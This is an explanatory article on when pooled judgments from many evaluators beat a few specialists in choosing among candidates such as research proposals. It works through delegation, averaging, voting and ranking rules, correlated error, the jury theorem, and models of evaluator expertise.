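# When a crowd of evaluators beats a few specialist experts at choosing among candidates

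## The choice between many evaluators and a few experts

Research funders, investors and product managers regularly have more options than they can pay for, and they must choose before anyone knows how the options will turn out. They can ask many people and pool the answers, or they can ask a few experts. Economists, psychologists and statisticians have studied this choice under names such as the wisdom of crowds, judgment aggregation and forecast combination.

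A foundation with 100 research proposals and money for 10 could hire three specialists and send each proposal to the one whose field is closest. Or it could ask fifty scientists with general backgrounds to score every proposal, then fund the ten with the best pooled scores. That would take 5,000 readings instead of 100. A specialist knows more about proposals in their own field, but each decision then depends on one person's opinion, and a proposal that falls between the three fields gets a reader who knows little about it. The fifty generalists may not know any given field well, but one odd judgment among them can't easily decide a proposal's fate.

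A candidate is one of the options, here a proposal. An evaluator is a person or model that judges candidates. A crowd is many evaluators whose judgments are pooled, most of whom are not specialists in the candidate at hand. A specialist is an evaluator who is accurate on candidates close to their own field and less accurate on those further away.

### Four rules for turning judgments into a choice

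In *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024) simulate organisations that choose among projects and compare several rules for choosing. Delegation gives each candidate to the evaluator whose expertise fits it best and uses only that evaluator's judgment. Sending a candidate to anyone else is a delegation error. Averaging scores each candidate by the mean of all evaluators' scores. Voting counts how many evaluators approve each candidate. Under ranking, or the Borda count, each evaluator puts the candidates in order and each position earns points. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second earns one and last earns none. Under every rule, the organisation then funds candidates from the top of the resulting list until the money runs out.

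The rules can disagree even with only three candidates and three evaluators. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's example, true quality ranges from −5 to 5, and an evaluator approves any candidate whose quality appears to be above zero.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Mean score | Approvals | Ranking points | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 7.1 | −11.7 | 4.4 | −0.07 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
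| Candidate 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Candidate 3 | 5.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 | −0.13 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With money for one project, averaging and voting both pick candidate 2, while ranking picks candidate 1, which is in fact the best. Evaluator B badly misjudges candidate 1. Under averaging, B's score of −11.7 outweighs the two favourable ones. Under ranking, B can do no more than put the candidate last, which lowers its total by two points. But ranking also discards how strongly an evaluator feels, so if B had been the only one to spot a fatal flaw, ranking would have reduced the weight of that warning.

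All three evaluators come from candidate 2's field, so they all score that candidate correctly. They are equally far from the other two candidates' fields, so the organisation has no basis for delegating those judgements to any one of them. If it trusted only A or only C, it would choose candidate 1, and if it trusted only B, it would choose candidate 2. With a specialist for each field, the model would give scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the organisation would make the right choice.

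### Noise, shared error and independence

Pooling judgments helps because people err in different directions. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes an exercise in which Duke professor Jack Soll asks students how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. The guesses range from $20 to $2,000, and a randomly chosen guess is off by $45 on average. The mean guess is $70, and the true answer is $69.

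This sort of error is noise. It differs from one evaluator to the next, and pooling the judgments reduces it because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. Shared error is the part that evaluators have in common. If every student forgot that coins leave gaps between them, all the guesses would shift upward, and adding more students would only make the average settle more firmly on the wrong number.

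Two evaluators are independent when the error of one gives no clue to the error of the other. They may still agree often, since two people who are usually right will usually agree. According to Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, evaluators usually err together because they have talked to each other, rely on the same evidence, or are influenced by the same surroundings. All three apply to the foundation's fifty generalists. They read the same text, with the same famous name on the cover, and a fashionable topic can raise all fifty scores at once.

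Full independence is rare. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed several decades of forecasting research and found that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so. In one study it cites, nine analysts forecast the earnings of 213 companies, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.92. Some of that correlation is expected, since analysts who are all close to the truth will also be close to each other. But combining the forecasts also helped little. The typical analyst missed by 24.7%, and the combined forecast missed by 22.7%. AI models seem to have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine models was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if the models had been independent.

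### Juries, an ox and a set of weights

The oldest mathematical result on the subject is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that settles a yes/no question, such as a defendant's guilt, by majority vote. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and judges independently of the others, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. When each juror is right 60% of the time, for example, a jury of three is right about 65% of the time and a jury of fifty-one about 93%. If each member is right less than half the time, perhaps because they are all systematically misled, the majority is less reliable than a single member and gets worse as the group grows. Three jurors who are each right 40% of the time reach the right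 verdict only about 35% of the time.

Later work supports Condorcet's conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but not his conclusion that huge groups are infallible. Dietrich and List extend the theorem from yes/no questions to judgments with many possible values, taking the median as the group's answer. They then relax its assumptions to allow for common causes behind the judgments and for situations in which the available evidence misleads everybody. If people are competent more often than they are misled, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly conclude in *Jury Theorems* that the infallibility of huge groups is an artifact of unjustified premises, but the greater reliability of larger groups is not.

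The best-known demonstration came from a livestock show in Plymouth. In *Vox Populi* (1907), the British statistician Francis Galton described a competition in which visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. He reported that the median of the 787 legible entries was 1,207 lb and the true weight was 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected these figures to 1,208 lb and 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb. One competitor guessed the exact weight too, but nobody could have identified that person beforehand.

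The founding example of crowd wisdom may well be an average of several hundred specialists' guesses rather than a case of a crowd beating experts. Perry-Coste (1907), a reader of *Nature*, raised this objection within weeks in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspecting that the great majority of such competitors were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and judged weights for a living. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wild, but he admitted having no facts to test the point and suggested that future entry cards ask for an occupation.

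Kate Gordon's experiment of 1924 is closer to the foundation's problem, because its subjects compared things with each other. Gordon had 200 people lift ten objects and rank them by weight, and then correlated each ranking with the true order (a correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 no relation). By Armstrong's account, single rankings averaged 0.41. Averaging the rankings of any five people raised the figure to 0.68, and averaging fifty raised it to 0.94. Eight years later J. R. Stroop found that averaging fifty rankings by the same person also beat a single ranking. Much of the gain can therefore come from repeated measurement, which reduces random error even when one person supplies all the rankings. Most of the error in a weight-lifting task is random, since everybody handles the objects themselves and has no particular reason to be wrong in the same direction.

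### Estimating, approving and selecting

Galton's competitors estimated a quantity, and Condorcet's jurors approved or rejected one option in isolation. The foundation has to select the best ten of a hundred candidates, so results from the other two tasks do not automatically apply.

Estimation is judged by distance from the truth, so every error the evaluators share makes the estimate worse. In selection only the order of the candidates matters, mostly near the top. If all fifty evaluators overrate every proposal by the same amount, their estimates are poor but they still select the best proposals. Conversely, scores that are close to the truth on average may still put the wrong candidates in the top ten, because the candidates that evaluators happened to overrate tend to rise to the top of a noisy list. A crowd that is good at guessing the weight of an ox has therefore shown only part of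 what selection requires. Its task was also easier, since anyone can look at an ox, but few people can tell whether a proposal in protein chemistry will work.

Approval raises a different question, which is whether an option is better than doing nothing. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, describe a board that must accept or reject a merger. It can make two mistakes, accepting a bad deal or turning down a good one, and a member's yes or no cannot fully convey how strong that member's evidence is. This loss of information may be tolerable for a single decision, but it becomes serious under a fixed budget. Böttcher and Klingebiel build on a model by Felipe Csaszar and J. P. Eggers (2013), who studied projects that come up for approval one at a time and found that majority voting usually did better than averaging. Voting does poorly once the organisation must choose 10 projects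 out of 100. With three evaluators, a project can receive only zero to three votes, and when the evaluators have the same expertise, an average of 31 projects receive three votes. The organisation then has to choose ten of these 31 by lot, although the best may be much better than the twentieth best.

According to *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects*, the vast majority of studies on crowds use number-guessing tasks, such as estimating how many jelly beans are in a jar, and far fewer have people put things in order.

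In *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014) collected 23 sets of rankings from undergraduates, on subjects from the order of the US presidents to the coming season's basketball standings. They pooled the rankings in two ways, by the Borda count and by a statistical model that infers how much each person knows. On the 44 presidents, both pooled rankings did as well as the best of the 26 participants. Results on the other subjects were generally similar, but there were exceptions, such as the populations of European cities, where a sizeable group of individuals clearly beat the model's pooled ranking. The students ranked complete lists, and a list can be good overall but still have the wrong items in its first few places.

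### How to tell who chose better

Studies use four different measures to judge whether a crowd chose better than specialists. The most direct is a later outcome, such as whether a venture survived, a forecast event happened, or a team finished where people had ranked it. In selection, though, outcomes mostly exist for the candidates that received money. If the crowd's favourite went unfunded, nobody learns how it would have done.

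Questions with known answers, such as quiz questions, avoid this problem because researchers can check every judgment. On the television game *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, the experts whom contestants consulted were reportedly right 65% of the time, and studio audiences 91%. The comparison is imperfect because contestants chose when to use each kind of help, and the experts may have received harder questions.

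Some studies treat expert opinion as the correct answer and measure how closely a crowd reproduces it. These studies can show whether a crowd is a cheap substitute for experts, but they cannot show a crowd beating them, because every disagreement counts as the crowd's mistake.

The remaining option is to measure agreement between two groups, or between a small group and a larger one. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) used scores that 91 people had given to health research ideas to examine how stable the collective opinion was as the sample grew from 15 to 90. This helps in deciding how many scorers to recruit, but it doesn't show whether the favoured ideas were good, since a group's opinion can be very stable even when its members share a large error. Accuracy can only be measured against a later outcome or a known answer.

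The comparison group matters nearly as much. In 30 comparisons that Armstrong reviewed, averaging several forecasts reduced error by an average of 12.5% relative to the typical single forecast. The combined forecasts beat the best forecaster only sometimes, under ideal conditions. The foundation's three specialists are presumably much better than the typical evaluator, so showing that a crowd outperforms its own average member is not enough to justify replacing them.

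Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. In mathematical theory and simulation, the modeller sets the true quality of every candidate, so accuracy can be measured exactly, but the results are only as realistic as the assumptions. Tests with known answers check real people's judgments in the same way. In contests over ventures, product ideas and theatre projects, crowds and experts have judged the same candidates with real money at stake, but the outcomes of unfunded projects are missing. Records from working peer-review systems show how applicants and appointed panels score the same proposals, though agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy. AI models are cheap enough to run that a panel of them can read all 100 proposals fifty times, but the panel works as a crowd only if the fifty readings are not in effect the same.

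## How number and independence of evaluators set the accuracy of a crowd

### The error of an average

Suppose N evaluators score the same research proposal and the foundation takes the mean. An evaluator's error is the score minus the proposal's true quality, and it can have three components. The first is a constant bias, b, the amount by which the evaluators all overrate every proposal. The second is an error they all make about this proposal in particular, for instance because it comes from a famous laboratory, and the third is noise, which is the error that remains.

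Let v be the variance of one evaluator's error, meaning its average squared distance from the constant bias. A share r of this variance comes from the error that all evaluators share about the proposal, and the remaining 1 − r is noise. The correlation between any two evaluators' errors is also r, because only the shared error makes them vary together.

Averaging leaves the constant bias and the common error as they were, since every score contains both in full. Only the noise shrinks. The mean of N independent errors has 1/N of the variance of a single one, so the expected squared error of the pooled score is

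b² + v[r + (1 − r)/N]

If b and r are both zero, the error is v/N and falls towards zero as the crowd grows. If r is 1, fifty evaluators are no better than one. If r is between 0 and 1, adding evaluators lowers the error towards b² + vr, but no further.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive the same expression, without the bias term, for professional forecasts of the US economy. They also prove that when accuracy varies from forecaster to forecaster and correlation varies from pair to pair, the expression still gives the average performance of all possible groups of size N, as long as v is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by v.

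The data come from a quarterly survey that began in 1968 and now has about 40 participants. The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. For growth in the next quarter, averaging five forecasts instead of using one reduced the expected squared error by 16%, and averaging fifteen reduced it by 18.5%. For inflation, the reductions were 34% and 39%. In both cases, five to ten forecasters provided most of the benefit.

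A convenient way to express the same thing is the effective number of evaluators. A group of M independent evaluators has an error variance of v/M. Setting that equal to v[r + (1 − r)/N] and solving for M gives

M = N/[1 + (N − 1)r]

which can never exceed 1/r.

| Error correlation r | 3 evaluators | 10 evaluators | 50 evaluators | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
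| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Five evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.3, no number of evaluators can match that. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a more extreme example of twelve people whose training is so similar that their biases correlate at 0.9. Together they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent people would. Averaging still reduces their individual noise to 0.29 of one member's, so the panel's scores are much steadier than one member's but almost as biased.

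### Three experts against a crowd

The formula gives the size at which a crowd becomes more accurate than a small expert panel. Suppose three experts read every proposal, each with an error variance of 1. They come from the same field, so their errors correlate at 0.3, and their pooled error is 0.3 + 0.7/3, or 0.533. Each generalist in the crowd has an error variance of 4, so a typical error is twice as large as an expert's, but the generalists have more varied backgrounds and their errors correlate at only 0.1. Neither group has a constant bias. The pooled error of a crowd of N generalists is 0.4 + 3.6/N, which equals 0.533 when N is 27, so a crowd of 28 or more is more accurate than the panel.

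This result is very sensitive to the correlation. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.12, the crowd needs more than 66 members, and at 0.13 it needs more than 261. At 0.15 the crowd's error cannot fall below 0.6, so the crowd never beats the experts. Deciding whether to recruit thirty people, three hundred or none therefore requires a precise estimate of the correlation, even when every evaluator's accuracy is known.

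The foundation planned to send each proposal to one specialist, who would be much less accurate than a panel of three. If the specialist's error variance is 1, it takes seven generalists to do better at r = 0.1 and nine at r = 0.15. But the crowd's advantage over the panel depends on experts being scarce. Seven experts would have a pooled error of 0.4, the lowest that generalists can reach at r = 0.1, and eight experts would beat a generalist crowd of any size at that correlation.

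### From estimates to choices

To choose between two proposals, rather than estimate the quality of one, the foundation compares their pooled scores. The gap between the scores combines the true difference in quality with the differences in common error and leftover noise. The constant bias cancels because it is the same in both scores. As Arbuzov points out for leaderboards of AI models, a bias can change the winner only if it favours particular candidates.

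An evaluator's strictness or leniency cancels out only if the same people score every candidate. If the foundation delegates, and a strict chemist scores the chemistry proposals while a lenient biologist scores the biology proposals, the difference in strictness affects the ranking. The cancellation also requires the foundation to compare scores. If evaluators instead approve every candidate that seems better than a fixed standard, a general tendency to overrate will produce more ties at the top.

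After removing the constant bias, the table converts the pooled errors from the worked comparison into chances of choosing the better of two proposals. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that the common error about one proposal is unrelated to the common error about the other, and that the proposals differ by one point.

| Who scores both proposals | Pooled error | Chance of choosing the better one |
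|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 4.00 | 64% |
| One expert | 1.00 | 76% |
| Three experts | 0.53 | 83% |
| Fifty generalists | 0.47 | 85% |
| Unlimited generalists | 0.40 | 87% |

On a close pair, the fifty generalists choose correctly about two percentage points more often than the three experts, but they require 47 more readings per proposal. Even an unlimited crowd is wrong 13% of the time, because in those cases the evaluators' shared errors favour the worse proposal by more than one point.

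In cases like these, a bigger crowd chooses less accurately. Suppose the better proposal deserves a 6 and the other a 5, but a famous name on the weaker proposal adds two points to everyone's score for it. Leaving other shared errors aside, a single generalist still picks the better proposal 35% of the time, because random errors in scoring sometimes offset the bias, but fifty generalists pick it only 0.4% of the time.

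Errors that jurors share also inflate the winner's score. Arbuzov calculates this inflation for twenty equally good models scored by jurors who each have their own tastes. Going from one juror to ten cuts the inflation by about two thirds if their tastes are unrelated, but only by about half if their tastes correlate at 0.9. Adding more jurors with tastes this closely correlated could never bring the reduction to 60%.

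Agreement between evaluators doesn't show how much error they share, so Arbuzov recommends having them repeatedly score cases with known answers. Repeated scores measure noise, comparing scores with the known answers measures bias, and comparing evaluators' errors case by case shows which ones they share. This is practical for AI models but hard for funders, who rarely have a set of old proposals of known quality.

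### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem describes how a group's size affects its accuracy when members vote instead of giving scores. The table gives the chance that the majority is right on a yes/no question if each voter is independently right with the same probability p.

| Chance that one voter is right | 5 voters | 9 voters | 21 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |
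| 60% | 68% | 73% | 83% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 27% | 17% | 2% |

Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members shows why the direction changes at one half. The newcomers change the result only if the existing majority is ahead by a single vote and both of them vote against it. If the group has 2m − 1 members and each voter is wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance that the newcomers turn a wrong result into a right one is proportional to pᵐ⁺¹qᵐ. The chance that they do the reverse is proportional to pᵐqᵐ⁺¹, with the same constant. The net gain is therefore proportional to pᵐqᵐ(p − q), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. In a close vote, the newcomers are more likely to supply whichever answer is more common in the population.

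For selection, the theorem applies most directly to a vote on which of two candidates is better. In the example above, the famous name lowered each generalist's chance of being right from 65% to 35%, which moved the crowd from the top half of the table to the bottom half. The theorem doesn't cover picking ten candidates out of a hundred from approval votes, where ties are the main problem.

With more than two options, the correct one wins if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) pooled British teenagers' answers to a 60-question intelligence test with up to eight options per question. The average participant got 36 questions right. As the crowd grew, the pooled score rose quickly at first and then hardly at all. Small crowds of people with similar scores did significantly better than their best member. This is close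 to the ideal case for voting, because each question has one correct answer and the teenagers answered without consulting each other.

Discussion before a vote can undo the independence that the theorem requires. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, argue that people in the majority rarely change their vote, so discussion tends to enlarge the majority whether or not it is right. In their example, a team must decide whether to buy software for $100,000 or build it, and building would cost less. Before discussion, the team's mean estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and 60% vote against building. After discussion, the mean estimate improves to $120,000, but 80% vote against building, because the members who changed their votes had moved their estimates towards the group average and past $100,000. Becker and colleagues conclude that groups that have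 to vote should do so independently, while groups that can average numbers may benefit from talking first.

### When a smaller group votes better

In practice voters differ in accuracy, and an organisation will usually try to recruit the good ones first, so each further recruit is a little less accurate than the last. Suppose the best available evaluator is right 90% of the time and everybody else 60% of the time. Adding two of the others and taking a majority vote reduces accuracy from 90% to 79%, because the two can outvote the best evaluator. It takes more than thirty of the others to get back to 90%.

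*Limits to the Wisdom of the Crowd in Idea Selection* (Csaszar, 2018) models this trade-off in a firm that decides by majority vote. The model includes the size of the population from which the firm recruits, how accuracy varies within it, and how well the firm can find the most accurate people. Under fairly common conditions, enlarging the crowd reduces performance. Even when the best crowd size is large, a much smaller crowd usually performs nearly as well. The best size depends heavily on how well the firm can identify accurate people, and large crowds are necessary only if everybody in the population has low accuracy.

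The model has two limits when applied to the foundation's problem. First, it uses majority voting, which gives the best evaluator the same weight as the worst. This is why weak recruits lower the crowd's accuracy so much, and a weighted average would reduce that effect. Second, the advantage of a small crowd depends on knowing which evaluators are accurate. Experiments on picking the best judges have tested this directly.

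Galesic and colleagues found a reason to prefer small groups even when all members are equally good and chosen at random. A committee faces both easy questions, which most experts get right, and misleading ones, which most get wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which kind is next. A large group will almost certainly be right on the easy questions and wrong on the misleading ones. A small group does nearly as well on the easy questions, and it is sometimes right on the misleading ones because most of its members happen to be among the few experts who know better.

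In the slides *Social learning strategies*, Galesic (2017) uses published data to estimate how often individual experts are right on easy and hard questions. For election forecasts, the estimates are 88% for easy elections and 34% for hard ones. If four in five elections are easy, the jury formula gives the following results.

| Group size | Easy elections | Misleading elections | All elections |
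|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 34% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 22% | 83% |
| 7 | 99% | 18% | 83% |
| 51 | 100% | 1% | 80% |

Galesic gives similar estimates for medical diagnosis (81% and 41%), economic forecasts (86% and 43%) and general knowledge (86% and 38%). In each case, experts are further above chance on easy questions than below it on misleading ones. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos make this a condition for moderate-sized groups to have an advantage in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*. The average expert must also be right more often than not across all questions. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, groups of about five to seven are likely to do best in such situations.

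The gain over a large group is only about three percentage points in this example, and it depends on how many questions are misleading. If none are misleading, the largest group is best.

Galesic presents the effect as particular to voting, because averaging diverse guesses always gives a larger group a smaller error when it estimates a quantity. But the foundation is choosing the better of two proposals, and averaging can produce the same pattern in that task. Suppose that evaluators on average rate the better proposal three points ahead in four pairs out of five, and one point behind in the fifth because of an error they share. With the generalists' noise from the earlier example, one evaluator chooses correctly 77% of the time, five do so 84% of the time, and fifty do so 80% of the time. This pattern requires clear leads to be common and shared errors to be small but large enough to put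 the worse proposal ahead. If the shared errors follow a bell curve, as in the earlier table, a larger crowd always chooses better on average.

### Diversity and ability

If large crowds fail because their members make the same mistakes, choosing members who think differently seems like a natural remedy. People often support this idea with an identity that the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. If three evaluators give scores of 3, 6 and 9 to a proposal that deserves a 5, their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7, and the variance of their scores is 6. The mean score is 6, so its squared error is 1, which equals 7 minus 6.

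Since variance can't be negative, the mean's error is never larger than the average individual error. This holds for any set of numbers, including guesses from people who know nothing, so it isn't evidence that a particular crowd is good. Becker and colleagues point out that more diversity doesn't necessarily mean less error, because the average individual error may change too. If the third evaluator gives a 12 instead of a 9, the variance rises from 6 to 14, but the average individual error rises more, from 7 to 18, so the mean gets worse. If all three evaluators instead talk and settle on the mean, diversity disappears but the group's error stays the same.

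Lu Hong and Scott Page make a stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated problem solvers looking for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver has three step sizes between 1 and 20. A solver with steps of 4, 12 and 13 checks the value 4 places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then tries 12 places, then 13, and continues until no step leads to a higher value. A group of ten chosen at random from the 6,840 possible solvers found higher values than a group of the ten that performed best alone. Hong and Page argue that this happens because the best solvers tend to resemble each other and so get stuck in the same places.

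They also proved a theorem that became known as "diversity trumps ability". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that it is close to a restatement of its assumptions. She explains that the theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that all of them together always do, and that several copies of one solver are no better than a single copy. It then compares two groups that are much larger than the number of distinct solvers. With six distinct solvers, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six. If someone instead makes 10,000 draws and keeps the best fifty, those fifty will almost certainly be copies of the same solver. The first group wins, but this has little to do with hiring, because people do not come in identical copies.

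Thompson reproduced the simulation result but disputed the explanation. If diversity had caused the random group's success, a group chosen for maximum diversity should have done even better. Thompson measured diversity as Hong and Page did, by how often two solvers have different step sizes in the same position. Groups with the highest possible diversity score performed worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

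Philosophers and social scientists have defended the original result. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) argues that diversity does explain the random groups' success, and that the dispute shows the need for a clearer way to measure diversity. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but considers the discussion of randomisation valuable. But in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of whether or when it does. One reason is that the models assign random values to the points on the circle. When neighbouring points have similar values, skill carries over from one place to another, and groups of the best performers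 do better.

The simulation has little bearing on selection, whoever is right about it. Hong and Page's solvers only move to a higher value, so a weak member can never do harm, whereas an evaluator who misjudges a proposal does, because the bad score goes into the average. The solvers also continue from where a colleague got stuck, which the foundation's evaluators don't do. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* is a closer match, because it reports simulations in which groups decide which of two options has the higher value. Some conditions favoured diversity and others favoured ability.

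### How much accuracy to give up for independence

In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) ask which types of forecaster a group should contain if their forecasts will be combined. They assume that forecasters of the same type are equally accurate and that their errors are more correlated with each other than with those of other types. The most accurate type should be the majority in a small group. In a large group, the majority should be the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance with each other, even if its members are individually less accurate.

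This is because the noise term in the pooled-error formula, v(1 − r)/N, becomes negligible as N grows, leaving only the covariance, vr. The experts from before have a covariance of 0.3, while generalists whose errors correlate at only 0.05 have a covariance of 0.2. A panel made up only of experts is therefore better at sizes up to 30, and one made up only of generalists is better above 31. If the generalists' errors correlate at 0.1, their covariance is 0.4 and the experts are better at every size. A low correlation is not enough to justify using less accurate people, because their larger errors also raise the covariance. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* extends the analysis to biased forecasters and finds that diversity and accuracy trade off linearly in large groups.

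These results measure forecast error, which includes constant biases that would cancel when choosing among candidates. Otherwise, they apply fairly well to selection if covariance refers to errors about particular candidates.

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, consider whether relying on one good judge would be better than using a crowd. They call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has an expected squared error no larger than that of one member picked at random. The random pick can favour people with good track records, so the definition covers an organisation that tries to find its best judge and sometimes succeeds. It also allows for biased members and correlated errors.

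Under this definition, crowds are wise in a wide range of circumstances. According to the full version of *When is a crowd wise?*, an organisation would have to pick a highly skilled judge almost every time to do better than a simple average. For example, take nine generalists with an error variance of 4 and one specialist with an error variance of 0.5, and let all their errors correlate at 0.1. The simple average of the ten has an error variance of 0.68. The specialist alone is more accurate, but an organisation that sometimes picks a generalist by mistake must pick the specialist about 95% of the time to beat the average. If the specialist's error variance is 1, the average is more accurate even than always picking the specialist.

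The same analysis shows that a crowd improves most on its individual members when their errors are negatively correlated rather than independent, so that one person tends to be too high when another is too low. This matters mainly for small panels. Diebold and colleagues note that when all pairs among N evaluators have the same correlation, it must be above −1/(N − 1). The errors of three evaluators can therefore correlate at nearly −0.5, but for fifty the limit is about −0.02, which is practically independent.

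A wise crowd in this sense may still be inaccurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports betting experiment in which the participants had systematic biases, and found that the crowd's predictions were better than those of individuals but not particularly good. The definition also compares the crowd only with its own members, not with outside specialists, and it concerns one judgment at a time. A foundation with a hundred proposals can choose a different reader for each one, so it does not need a single person who is best at everything. A proposal's subject is often a good guide to the right reader.

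## How spread of expertise and breadth of the pool decide when to delegate

Whether a firm should send each proposal to the reader with the closest field depends on how well the readers' fields cover the proposals' subjects. In *Organizational Decision Making*, Csaszar and Eggers (2013) built a mathematical model of the problem. In the model, a firm can let one individual decide on an opportunity, delegate the decision to an expert, take a majority vote or average everyone's opinions. Böttcher and Klingebiel kept the main parts of the model but gave the firm a fixed budget, so it has to pick the best few projects from a list.

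### Accuracy as distance

Each candidate has a quality, q, and a field, t, and each evaluator has a field of expertise, e. In the standard version, quality lies between −5 and 5 and a candidate's field between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The fields are points on a line: chemistry might be near 0, physiology near 5 and ecology near 10. An evaluator's score for a candidate is

score = q + noise

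where the noise follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of |t − e|, the distance between the two fields. Evaluators make no mistakes about candidates exactly in their own field. At a distance of 1, about two thirds of their scores fall within one point of the true quality. At a distance of 5, two thirds fall within five points, which is little help when quality itself only ranges over ten.

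The evaluators in this model are equally skilled and differ only in where they are on the line. A generalist is near the middle, never very far from a candidate but rarely very close. The spread of expertise, β, which the modelling papers call knowledge breadth, is the distance from the middle evaluator to each of the outer ones, so three evaluators have the fields 5 − β, 5 and 5 + β.

### Three evaluators who cover the pool

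Suppose the three evaluators are at 5/3, 5 and 25/3, a spread of 3.33. Each is then in the middle of one third of the line, so no candidate is more than 5/3 from the nearest evaluator. Under delegation, the distance between a candidate and its evaluator is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5/3, so the mean squared noise is (5/3)²/3, or 0.93.

Under averaging, the noise in the pooled score of a candidate in field t has the variance

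[(t − 5/3)² + (t − 5)² + (t − 25/3)²]/9

Over the whole pool, the mean squared distance is 8.33 for the middle evaluator and 19.44 for each of the outer two. The noise variance of the three evaluators' average score is the sum of these distances, 47.2, divided by nine, which is 5.25. This is more than five times the noise variance of delegation, even though averaging uses three times as many readings. For a candidate in field 1, the nearest evaluator's score has a noise variance of 0.4, but the other two evaluators are so far away that the mean of all three has a variance of 7.8.

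The table gives the same calculation for other spreads. The figures illustrate the model and follow directly from its assumptions, without any simulation.

| Spread β | Evaluators' fields | Mean squared noise, delegation | Mean squared noise, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 8.33 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 4.28 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 | 1.93 | 3.67 |
| 3.33 | 1.67, 5, 8.33 | 0.93 | 5.25 |
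| 5 | 0, 5, 10 | 2.08 | 8.33 |

With no spread, the three evaluators are interchangeable, so delegation means ignoring two of them, whereas averaging all three cuts the noise to a third. Delegation becomes less noisy than averaging at a spread of about 1.4 and works best at 3.33. Beyond that, the outer evaluators are too close to the ends of the line, leaving gaps between them and the middle one.

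Averaging only gets worse as the spread of expertise grows. An organisation that plans to average should therefore recruit people from the middle of the pool, and one that plans to delegate should recruit from across it. The usual advice that a crowd should be diverse doesn't apply to averaging here, because diversity helps a crowd by making its members' errors less alike, and in the model those errors are already unrelated.

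Neither delegation nor simple averaging makes the best use of three scores. For a candidate in field 3.33, halfway between two evaluators, averaging those two evaluators' scores gives a noise variance of 1.4, compared with 2.8 for delegating to either one and 3.4 for averaging all three. More generally, an organisation could weight each score by the inverse of the evaluator's squared distance from the candidate, which is never noisier than delegation or simple averaging. The organisation would need to know the distances fairly well, whereas delegation only requires knowing who is closest.

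### Choosing ten or thirty out of a hundred

Böttcher and Klingebiel simulated an organisation with three evaluators and 100 candidate projects, running each setting 200,000 times. They measured performance by the total true quality of the chosen projects. An organisation that could see the true quality of every project would score 44.6 on average when choosing ten, and 104.0 when choosing thirty.

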